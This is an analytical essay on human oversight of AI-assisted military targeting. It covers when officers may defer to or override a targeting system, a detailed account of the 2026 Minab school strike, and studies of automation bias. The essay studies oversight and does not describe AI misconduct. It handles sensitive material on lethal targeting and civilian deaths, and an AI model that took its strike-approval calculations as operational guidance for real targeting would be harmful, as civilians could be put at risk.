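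A certificate she could use might read: "Version 14 was tested in October on 400 nominated buildings at the edges of towns in this region. Ground teams later visited every site and found that 340 were rocket stores. Of the 60 mistakes, 41 were builders' yards. Officers with eight minutes were right about 320. This certificate is valid until the next update." It would fit on a card, and most of it could be shared without revealing how the sensors work. It would show her that the system was right 85% of the time and officers 80%, a much smaller margin than its makers might advertise, and that most of its mistakes were of the kind she suspects. The certifiers would keep the rest: the calibration results, the rates of missed and false detections, and the evidence for what each building was. Reviewers who don't work for the maker should be able to inspect those records.

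Officers can also contribute evidence. When the Air Force uses AI for narrow tasks, its operators can have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, an officer named Cropsey says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. That intuition is more useful if someone checks it against the facts. A unit could pick 20 nominations at random each week and send a drone or a patrol to establish what was there. These checks couldn't prove that the system is right nine times in ten, but they could reveal a much higher error rate. If the error rate in this town had risen to 40%, the unit would expect to find about eight mistakes among the 20, and would find two or fewer less than once in 200 weeks.

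## Limits of scope

A targeting system's scope is the set of questions and conditions for which someone has shown it to be reliable. An officer who knows that a system correctly identified 90% of buildings has a reason to defer to it about similar buildings, but she may have no reason to defer to it about people or about buildings in another country.

Raz thought that all authority is limited in a similar way. He called his test piecemeal because it can give different results for different people and different subjects. A government may have authority over most citizens about which drugs are safe, but perhaps not over an expert pharmacologist, who knows more about them than its officials do. She may still have to follow its rules about bridges. Similarly, an officer who arrived last week might do well to follow the system's judgment about a building, but an analyst with three years' experience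 of the town should judge it for himself. If the same analyst has never assessed ships, he may need the system's help with those.

A related legal idea is jurisdiction, the range of matters that a court or official has the power to decide. A driver fined by a traffic court on weak evidence has to pay or appeal, but if the same court annuls his marriage, the annulment has no effect, however good the court's reasons. People can therefore ask whether a court has jurisdiction without retrying the case. Likewise, an officer can ask whether a nomination falls within the system's scope without first deciding what the building is. This is useful because the system may be better than she is at identifying the building.

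The comparison is limited because a legislature can extend a court's jurisdiction by passing a law, but an army can't extend a system's scope by order. Authorising the system's use in cities would only permit officers to use it there.

Trust in a targeting system has to extend beyond the exact conditions of its trials, since no two nights are the same. Extending it is reasonable when whatever made the system succeed is still present. If the software recognises launchers by the shape of their rails, repainting the launchers shouldn't matter, but covering them with a tarpaulin might. People usually have some idea of what a human expert's skill consists of. A doctor who is good at diagnosing pneumonia has probably learned to diagnose bronchitis too, and can say when a case is beyond her. When nobody knows what a system relies on, its users have less basis for extending their trust, so they need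 to test it under more conditions.

### Six dimensions of scope

A targeting system's scope has at least six dimensions: the question asked, the class of target, the place and terrain, the age of the data, the enemy's behaviour and the pace of use.

A trial can show that a system recognises rocket launchers without showing that it can tell a working launcher from a wreck or detect whether anyone lives next door. It is easy to miss the change from one question to another because the picture on the screen may stay the same. Performance can also vary with the class of target. Software that is good at recognising tanks, which have distinctive shapes, may be poor with vans, which both armies and civilians use. Terrain matters too, as the drop in models' success between Afghanistan and the Philippines suggests.

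How long data stays accurate depends on the target. A ten-year-old record of where a bridge stands is probably still correct, while a record of where a truck is parked may be wrong in ten minutes. Records of buildings can mislead because a building's use can change while it stays in place, so an officer can confirm its location without learning anything about who is inside.

Opponents also make targets harder to detect. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A trial against vehicles parked in the open would produce a much higher detection rate.

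The pace of strikes affects the people using the software more than the software itself. Suppose analysts can independently review 40 targets a day. If the force strikes 40 a day, they can review every target. At 400 a day, nine in ten go unreviewed, even if the system is as accurate as before. The force's record at the slower pace depended partly on those reviews, so it doesn't apply at the faster pace.

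### From trucks in the desert to a man on a roof

In a hypothetical case, a targeting system nominates 600 vehicles in open desert. The army tests the system by sending patrols to the sites, and they find that 564 of the nominations, or 94%, were correct. The system can also mark people and scores them on the same scale, but nobody has tested how well it does this.

Two months later the fighting reaches a city. An officer's screen shows a man on a roof with the label "fighter" and a score of 94%. She remembers the same number from the trial.

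However, the trial provides little evidence about this man. The software can identify a truck with launch rails by how it looks from above, but it has to infer that a man is a fighter from what he carries and whom he meets. This man is carrying a long tube, which may be a weapon or a pipe for the water tank. The city also allows a mistake that the desert trial was unlikely to reveal, because a truck in open country rarely disappears from view, while people in a city go in and out of buildings all day. If one man walks into a stairwell and another comes out on the roof, the software may join their movements into a single track and attribute the first man's meetings to the second.

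Real targets are also rarer in a city street than on a desert track, which by itself raises the share of wrong nominations. The legal question is different too, because an army truck is a military objective, but a man who once carried ammunition for a neighbour may now be a civilian whom it is unlawful to attack.

The system could be excellent at recognising fighters, but the officer has no reason to think so. She can still let it search for men on roofs and use other means to check what it finds. If it marked an army truck in the same street, only the surroundings would have changed, and a short trial on trucks in cities might be enough to restore her trust.

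### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, in a building that had once been part of the base. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, reports that when workers fenced the building off between 2013 and 2016, they also removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. A satellite analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and finds an outdoor play area in images from as early as 2017. The school had also had an online presence for years.

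The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains records on foreign military sites, still listed the building as part of the base. One analyst had identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, a US official told the Associated Press for *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). But the analyst's note reportedly wasn't in the target database, and the people who developed targets didn't know about it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports flaws in the DIA's databases and a delay in moving from the older MIDB to the newer MARS.

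Other safeguards had weakened. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who had worked in its civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that colleagues knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

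Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., teachers in Minab telephoned parents to collect their children. The missiles struck while families were still on their way. Just Security puts the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45 and reports that three Tomahawk cruise missiles struck in quick succession. After the first hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile struck. The Associated Press found that munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound but could not verify how many hit the school.

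Airwars has the best-documented count of the dead. By July it had identified 157 people by name: 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 staff and five parents. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168. In late November O'Connor put the toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported a higher figure, 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, an American television station.

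On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that the military's investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years, as KEYT reports. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States had carried out the attack. Admiral Cooper later testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In October, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that senior officials intended to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and as of 26 November the Pentagon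 had not released the findings. By comparison, after an American strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility in less than a month.

### The dispute over the role of AI

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the base was a deliberate target, chosen in advance, probably from a list that people had built up over decades. Many people had blamed AI at first, but the military mostly used it to find unknown or moving targets. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the Minab strike with earlier American ones, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people, two years before Project Maven began.

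The question is still open, however. Just Security reports that investigators were examining whether AI-assisted mapping tools had passed on the old label or failed to flag it, though officials called an AI error unlikely. If Maven took the label from the DIA's records without checking it, the software may have made an existing mistake look better supported than it was. By November, according to O'Connor, media reports based on accounts from US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

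These accounts can all be true. People may have maintained the faulty record, and others may have relied on software to catch a fault it had no means of catching. But the evidence for the first claim is stronger. The reported findings trace the error to data that people maintained. The reports of over-reliance on AI don't identify an output that anyone wrongly trusted, so Minab can't show how often Maven misidentifies buildings.

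The case does show that people can rely on a source beyond its scope even when the source is an ordinary database. The DIA's label had presumably been correct when the building was part of the base. It recorded what the building was when someone last examined it, and officers used it to determine what the building was in February 2026. Each later check could repeat the mistake. As Just Security points out, a military lawyer who reviewed the folder would have seen the same label, so a legal review would not have exposed the error.

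Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare satellite images and search public sources, and the school appeared even in Iranian business listings. That is plausible for a tool set up to look for such changes. But under the practice his sources describe, human reviewers look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and send one for computer comparison only if they notice an anomaly. In Minab, reviewers would have had to notice a change themselves before they used the software, which was the tool best at finding changes.

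### Who has to notice

The approving officer can't always notice when a system is outside its scope, even though she makes the final decision. She can notice that the question has changed from trucks to people, but she can't tell that a record is ten years old if her screen gives no date. An officer looking at the Minab folder, for example, would have seen a naval base.

Software can catch some of these cases. After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell whether a building is in military or civilian use. But it can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst resolves a flag and nobody updates the record, the old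 label may reappear in the next list.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian since anyone last checked them. The software flags 16 of these, along with 98 of the 980 that are still military. Analysts who spend half an hour on each of the 114 flags need 57 hours, compared with 500 hours to recheck the whole list. If they resolve every flag correctly, four wrong targets remain. This is a large improvement, provided officers don't take the absence of a flag to mean that a target is still military. The software may have missed the remaining four because it had nothing to compare, as with a clinic that opened in an old barracks without changing the outside.

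A simpler safeguard is an expiry date. The system could nominate only buildings that someone had examined within the last, say, six months. It would only need to read a date, not recognise a playground. This would have to be the date someone last examined the building, because correcting a spelling mistake in the file also makes the file look recent. Commanders in a fast campaign would be tempted to waive the rule, so someone other than the officer under time pressure should have to approve a waiver.

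Who can notice a limit most easily depends on the limit:

| Dimension | A change that leaves the scope | Who can most easily notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question asked | From "is this a launcher?" to "may we attack its crew?" | The officer |
| Class of target | From trucks to people | The system, if its makers block untested classes |
| Place and terrain | From desert to city | The system, from the coordinates, or the officer |
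| Age of the data | A label from before the building changed hands | The system, if the record has the date of the last look |
| Enemy behaviour | Fighters start using bread vans | Analysts who check what strikes hit |
| Pace of use | From 40 strikes a day to 400 | The commander |

The officer can't do most of this work herself, but she can ask whether somebody has done it. If she doesn't know whether a nomination is within the system's scope, she should treat it as outside, because she has no evidence that the record applies to it. Critics could object that this rule would stop too many strikes, since conditions tonight will always be new in some way. The rule is workable if the force tells her in advance which differences matter and shows on the screen which ones apply to each nomination.

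Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. An army can hardly blame the officer for failing to see a date on the screen if it never asked for one to be shown there.

### What US policy and the ICRC ask for

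American targeting doctrine already required current data before the strike on Minab. Under the joint targeting manual, which Just Security cites, officers are to review intelligence from all sources and not simply accept a label inherited from a database. The same analysis finds the use of years-old data on a fixed site hard to reconcile with the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* concludes more firmly from the preliminary findings that the military did not take all feasible precautions. It adds that no military should base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations.

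The main Pentagon policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period, area and other conditions that the commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask its operator for further input. Designers therefore have to build in a way of detecting some of these limits. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but it is less clear how far it covers software that only recommends targets. In a letter to Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked about recommendations from "AI-enabled decision support systems" separately from weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to a lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

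These rules may be changing. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego warned that a hurried update could weaken reviews that keep systems within their intended use and protect them from enemy manipulation.

The ICRC's 2021 recommendations also concern autonomous weapons, but they set several of the same kinds of limit. The ICRC asks states to restrict the types of target, for example to objects that are military by nature, and to limit how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon operates. It also suggests using the weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and calls for human supervisors who can intervene in time.

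The ICRC's distinction between objects that are "military by nature" and those that are military only through their use could also help with targeting systems. A tank is military wherever it is, while an ordinary building is a lawful target only as long as its military use lasts. A force could therefore let officers rely on the software's identification of a tank if the picture was recent, but require new evidence of a building's current use before each strike.

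## Grounds for override

An officer might doubt a nomination even when it is well within the system's scope. With the accuracies used earlier (95% for the system and 70% for the officer, with independent mistakes), the system is right in about eight of every nine cases where she doubts it, so most of her rejections would be mistakes. But if she is never allowed to reject a nomination, her approval adds nothing to the system's output, and it is unclear what she is judging.

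Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon they can't call back if they have already limited where it may be used and against what. He compares the weapon to an office thermostat, which stays under its owner's control while it adjusts the heating by itself. A commander who sets the limits on a targeting system could claim this kind of control. An approving officer usually hasn't set them, and if she also can't reject a nomination, she has very little control over the decision.

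The operator needs grounds for override, which are reasons that entitle her to reject a recommendation while still trusting the system in general. These reasons have to be better than her ordinary doubts at identifying the system's mistakes.

### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

The seriousness of a mistake is a difficult ground for an officer to use in rejecting a nomination, for a reason Raz gave in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). To find out whether an authority has made a great mistake, a person may have to work through all the reasons again, which defeats the purpose of having the authority. By contrast, a clear mistake is one that someone can recognise without redoing the reasoning.

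Raz illustrates the difference between clear and large mistakes with a sum of about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, though perhaps by less than one. Another total may be wrong by thousands, and nobody can tell without adding the numbers again. Raz took no position on whether clear mistakes cancel an authority's directives, but he thought an authority could still do its job if they did.

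Suppose a nomination describes a two-storey building but the picture shows only one storey. The officer can see the discrepancy, which may be a typing error or may mean that the coordinates belong to a different building, so she has good reason to stop even though it is small. Striking a clinic that had opened in an old barracks would be a far worse mistake, but if the outside of the building had not changed, nothing on her screen would reveal it. Her power to override does not protect the patients, who depend on whoever keeps the records.

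A mistake can also seem clear when there isn't one, as when Grundmann's beginner in logic finds a valid argument absurd. The test in Raz's sum works because the rule about decimals is simple enough for even someone who is bad at long sums to apply reliably. Similarly, an officer who is generally bad at reading pictures may have a very good record of recognising a red crescent on a roof.

### The professor with a broken leg

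The psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In his best-known example, a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to give a 90% probability that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then a doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick to the prediction, even if the formula predicts cinema visits better than any person.

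The case is easy because the formula does not already account for broken legs, and the fact is simple to establish and nearly settles the question. An analyst's note identifying a building as a school, like the one that reportedly never reached the target database before the Minab strike, would be a broken leg in this sense if the approving officer saw it.

The people at the gate of the building at the edge of town are weaker evidence. At 95% accuracy and even prior odds, a nomination counts 19 to one in favour of a rocket store. Suppose that queues form at 25% of shops and 1% of rocket stores, and that the system can't recognise queues. A definite queue then counts 25 to one in favour of a shop, which is enough to make a shop more likely. But the officer sees only some people who may be queuing, and men unloading rockets also stand at gates. If what she sees is three times as common at shops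 as at rocket stores, the building is still about 86% likely to be a rocket store. She should reject the nomination if she requires 90% confidence, but not if she requires 80%.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends that designers find out whether the person is likely to have information the model lacks. If so, and she keeps the final decision, they should help her judge how well she is likely to do compared with the model, for instance by using the results of earlier cases.

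### Lange's four conditions

On Lange's account, users should defer to a highly reliable system by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain for which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

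The earlier case of a system tested on trucks that nominates a man on a roof meets the condition about domain.

Recurring errors can justify a narrow exception to deference. If a certificate shows that most of the system's mistakes involved builders' yards, the operator has a reason to hold back on buildings with long crates outside, while still trusting the system about tanks. A single mistake is a much weaker reason, though people often react strongly to one. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes early experiments in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make errors, even when it continued to do better than the human alternative.

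When two comparable sources disagree, the officer's own reading can be decisive. Suppose a second system, also right 95% of the time and with independent mistakes, classifies the building as a shop. The two answers cancel out and the odds are even. If she also thinks it is a shop, the chance that it is a rocket store falls to 30%, although she is much less reliable than either system. If the second source is right only 90% of the time, the chance of a rocket store is 68% before she adds her own view.

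The condition about independent reasons covers the broken leg, but it also covers much else, because almost any picture contains something the software plausibly did not consider, such as a washing line or an odd shadow. Lange's condition specifies when an officer may use her own reasons, but not how much they should count. An officer who withholds deference does not have to reject the nomination. Lange suggests that she can weigh her reasons against the system's conclusion, or give them to the system and ask for a new assessment. For example, she might mark the people at the gate and see whether the score drops. If she is still in doubt, the legal presumption in favour of civilians applies.

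Lange thinks these conditions support human oversight without any moral premise, because somebody has to notice when one of them holds, but this assumes that people are good at noticing.

### What happened when people overrode algorithms

Bail courts provide some of the best evidence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges rejected 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release, or 18% overall.

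A judge who releases more people than the algorithm would may simply be more lenient. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate to see which chose safer people to release. They also had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, they could estimate this for defendants detained by stricter judges from the behavior of those released by lenient ones.

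On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override. About 90% did worse than the algorithm, but the remaining 10% did better.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. The unskilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors in the case, which predicted a lot. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after an unrelated defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and unskilled judges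 on demographic factors such as race.

These results count against overriding the system merely because a person has extra information. Most of the judges had extra information, and it made their decisions worse. Similarly, an officer who lost friends to a rocket last week may mistake ordinary crates for rocket crates, and one who has just read about a bombed school may mistake other places for playgrounds.

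Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) found something similar in *Discretion in Hiring*, a study of 15 firms that hired people for routine service jobs. A test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The study covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began. An exception meant hiring, say, a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed for 6% to 7% less time, an important difference in jobs where half the workers left within about three months.

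At the firms that measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers. Green applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. The data did not include job offers, however, so in some apparent exceptions the green applicant may have turned the job down. The managers also generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes, much like an approving officer who never finds out what her strikes hit.

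*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses about 1,900 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly chose the bail hearings in which the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation. Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it about a quarter of the time, usually to be more lenient. Seeing it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate, but following it in every case would probably have been worse, because the algorithm recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended if released without cash bail. Overriding was mostly sensible in Dane County but mostly a mistake in the first city, which suggests that an army can't borrow its override policy from another force with a different system.

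In laboratory experiments, the effect of combining a person with an AI also depends on which performs better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was the better of the two, but 0.46 better than people alone where people were.

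In one set of experiments, people working alone detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, an officer who is right 70% of the time will probably be bad at choosing when to overrule a system that is right 95% of the time.

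That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers treat this finding as exploratory. It gives some support to letting a targeting system identify buildings while the officer judges the harm to the neighbours.

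### An override that can only stop a strike

These studies mostly judged overrides by their effect on overall performance. A bail judge who overrides can err in either direction, by releasing a dangerous person or detaining a harmless one. An approving officer can normally only reject targets the system nominates, and can't add a building to the list on a hunch.

If the system is 95% accurate, the officer is 70% accurate, and their mistakes are independent, the system wrongly nominates 5% of shops and the officer misreads 30% of those. Requiring both to agree before a strike therefore reduces the share of shops approved for attack to 1.5% (0.05 × 0.30). But both correctly identify only 66.5% of rocket stores (0.95 × 0.70), so the force misses 33.5% of them instead of 5%.

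| Rule for approving a strike | Shops wrongly approved | Rocket stores missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system decides | 5% | 5% |
| The officer decides | 30% | 30% |
| Both must agree | 1.5% | 33.5% |
| Either is enough | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| The system decides unless the officer sees a sign on a fixed list | 3% | 6% |

If shops and rocket stores are equally common, requiring agreement lowers overall accuracy from 95% to 82.5%. This override fails by the standard used in most studies, yet it prevents 70% of the wrongful strikes that the system would cause. An officer can know that most of her rejections are mistakes and still have good reason to make them, if wrongly destroying a shop is bad enough to pass the eight-to-one test calculated earlier.

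The fourth row shows why it matters that her override works in only one direction. If officers could also order strikes on buildings the system had classified as shops, a third of all shops would be at risk. An army that wanted to use its officers' judgment to find more targets would need much better evidence that the officers were right.

The last row uses invented figures for an officer who rejects a nomination only when she sees something on a short list, such as a red crescent, a playground or a definite queue. The system nominates 50 of 1,000 shops and 950 of 1,000 rocket stores. A listed sign appears at 20 of the nominated shops and 10 of the nominated rocket stores, so she rejects 30 nominations and is right about 20. This prevents fewer wrongful strikes than requiring agreement, but it misses one rocket store for every two shops spared, while requiring agreement misses about eight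 for every shop spared. Although the officer is less reliable than the system, most of her overrides are correct because she relies only on signs that she can read well and that the system misses.

All this protection disappears if the officer copies the system. She then approves every nomination, and the force strikes 5% of shops even though its procedures still list two checks. If she copies half the time, regardless of what the building is, and judges for herself the other half, the force strikes 3.25% of shops. A commander who assumed the two checks were independent would expect 1.5%.

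People may also copy recommendations most often when doing so causes the most harm. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. By contrast, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, found frequent overrides and no evidence of over-reliance. It cites one study in which the influence of recommendations declined over time. However, judges rarely have to explain a delay to a superior, as someone holding up a strike might.

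### What makes an override real

An officer can have a reject button without being in a position to use it. Wood argues that someone who has to press a button before each attack may still lack the understanding of the machine and the situation that real control requires. An override can protect people only if the officer has time to judge, information of her own, and freedom from penalties for overriding the system.

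Reviewing thirty nominations at eight minutes each takes four hours. If the force wants all thirty decided within an hour, she has two minutes for each, and her 70% accuracy may no longer apply. If nominations lapse when she runs out of time, the force will miss some targets. If commanders instead expect her to approve whatever she hasn't examined, she no longer provides any check on those nominations.

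The officer also needs information that the system has not used, such as live video of the gate or a call to someone who knows the street. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which AI predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists had contextual information about the case. She should record her own reading before she sees the system's label, because the label might influence her reading.

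Fear of blame can subtly discourage overrides. Albright, an economist, studied bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with an algorithmic recommendation. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with judges expecting less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended it. An officer may reason in the same way, because she can cite the system's nomination if she mistakenly approves a strike on a shop, but not if she rejects a rocket store whose rockets then hit a town.

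Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little.

Even without a formal penalty, an officer may feel that she can reject only so many nominations before her commander loses patience. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model overrides as a limited budget. A person with a fixed number left should use one only if the benefit now is at least as great as the expected benefit of keeping it for later. Suppose the officer has one rejection left for two nominations. There is an even chance that she will have no reason to reject the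 second, and otherwise rejecting it would save four civilians on average. Keeping the rejection would then save an expected two lives, so under this rule she should approve the first strike even if she expects it to kill one civilian for nothing.

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of how caseworkers in St. Louis assigned homeless households to shelters or to scarcer transitional housing. When places in either became free, caseworkers made more exceptions in its favour. Caseworkers have to ration beds when there are too few, but an officer's duty not to attack civilians applies to every nomination. An army that limits how many nominations she may reject is therefore asking her to approve strikes she believes are unlawful.

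A force can review overrides without penalizing the officers who made them, and it needs to know whether those overrides are any good. A rejected building is usually still standing, so someone may be able to visit it and check. Ranking individual officers would be unreliable, however. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average, and most of their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show how well that judge performed. A force could learn more by pooling the results for each ground for override. If officers had rejected 40 nominations because of a queue at the gate, and later visits found shops at 36 of them, the next officer who saw a queue could compare that track record with the system's.

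## When deference becomes abdication

Suppose an officer who can reject nominations approves every one for a month. She may have had good reasons each time, or she may have stopped judging in the first week, and her log would look the same in either case. Under the working definition, she abdicates if she approves targets because a system nominated them, without reasons for trusting it, limits on that trust or readiness to withdraw it. The definition leaves unclear whether she must lack all three or only one. It also leaves unclear whether it matters how long she spends on each approval, which critics of fast targeting usually measure.

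### Not looking, and looking but following anyway

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence against it. Researchers usually divide the resulting mistakes into commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Jovchevski and colleagues instead divide them by how the person treated the contrary evidence. They call the automation bias weak if the person never looked at that evidence, and strong if the person looked at it and followed the system anyway.

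The officer at the edge of the town would show the weak kind of bias if she approved the strike without opening the imagery, which is one click away. She would show the strong kind if she saw what looked like a queue of customers but approved the strike because she trusted the system more than it deserved. Evidence counts as available only if someone with her training could have recognised it as contrary with reasonable effort. She would not be showing bias if she missed evidence in a database that she can't search in eight minutes.

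Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias as negligence, because ordinary care would have avoided the risk to others. Strong automation bias is harder to fault, since the operator did look at the evidence. They argue that armies keep a person in the decision so that someone will judge whether these particular people may be killed. If she sets aside evidence against the nomination because the system is usually right, she is relying on the software's record instead of the facts about the building, and is not making the judgment she was put there to make. They suggest that a mistaken killing of this kind is morally more troubling than the same killing by a fully autonomous weapon, to which the army had openly handed the decision.

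This can't be a reason to condemn everyone who follows the system despite contrary evidence. In the earlier example, 89% of the nominations that the officer doubted were still correct. Jovchevski and colleagues themselves define overtrust as relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and she may not be doing that. Her deference would be harder to defend if nothing in the picture could have changed her mind. Someone could test this by asking her, before she learns what the building was, what she would have needed to see to refuse. If she can't name anything, looking at the picture played no part in her decision.

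### Pilots, students and pathologists

In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues gave flight crews an engine emergency in a NASA simulator. Some crews had a paper checklist and others an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. The electronic checklist recommended shutting down the first engine, although ordinary gauges showed worse damage to the second. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, report that three quarters of the crews with the electronic checklist shut down the first engine, compared with one quarter of those with paper. Recordings showed that the crews with the electronic checklist also discussed much less information before deciding. The study was small, but their behavior is what weak automation bias would look like in a cockpit.

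Linda Skitka, Mosier and a NASA colleague later tested 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid (Aviation Today, 2000). The researchers told the students that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments could not. When the aid failed to announce a problem, the students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. They knew the aid's limits and still didn't watch the gauges, so an officer who can recite a system's weaknesses may not be guarding against them. However, *Automation*, from the same research programme, found that the aid modestly improved performance on events where it made no error.

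Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 trained pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with advice from an AI model. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. On average, their estimates were still closer to the true percentage with the AI's advice.

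Jovchevski and colleagues treat those 38 cases as strong automation bias because the experts had already reached the right answer themselves, but that reading is doubtful. After two weeks, an expert may have forgotten her first estimate and not known that she was overruling it. Also, nobody repeated the task without the AI, and pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal, so some of the 38 estimates may have changed by chance.

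The same experiment also tested time pressure by giving the experts a ten-second countdown for half the images. They abandoned correct answers for wrong advice in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But when they did so, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. With so few cases, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on how often they did this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathologists, found that they relied more on the AI under time pressure and that professional experience seemed to reduce this reliance.

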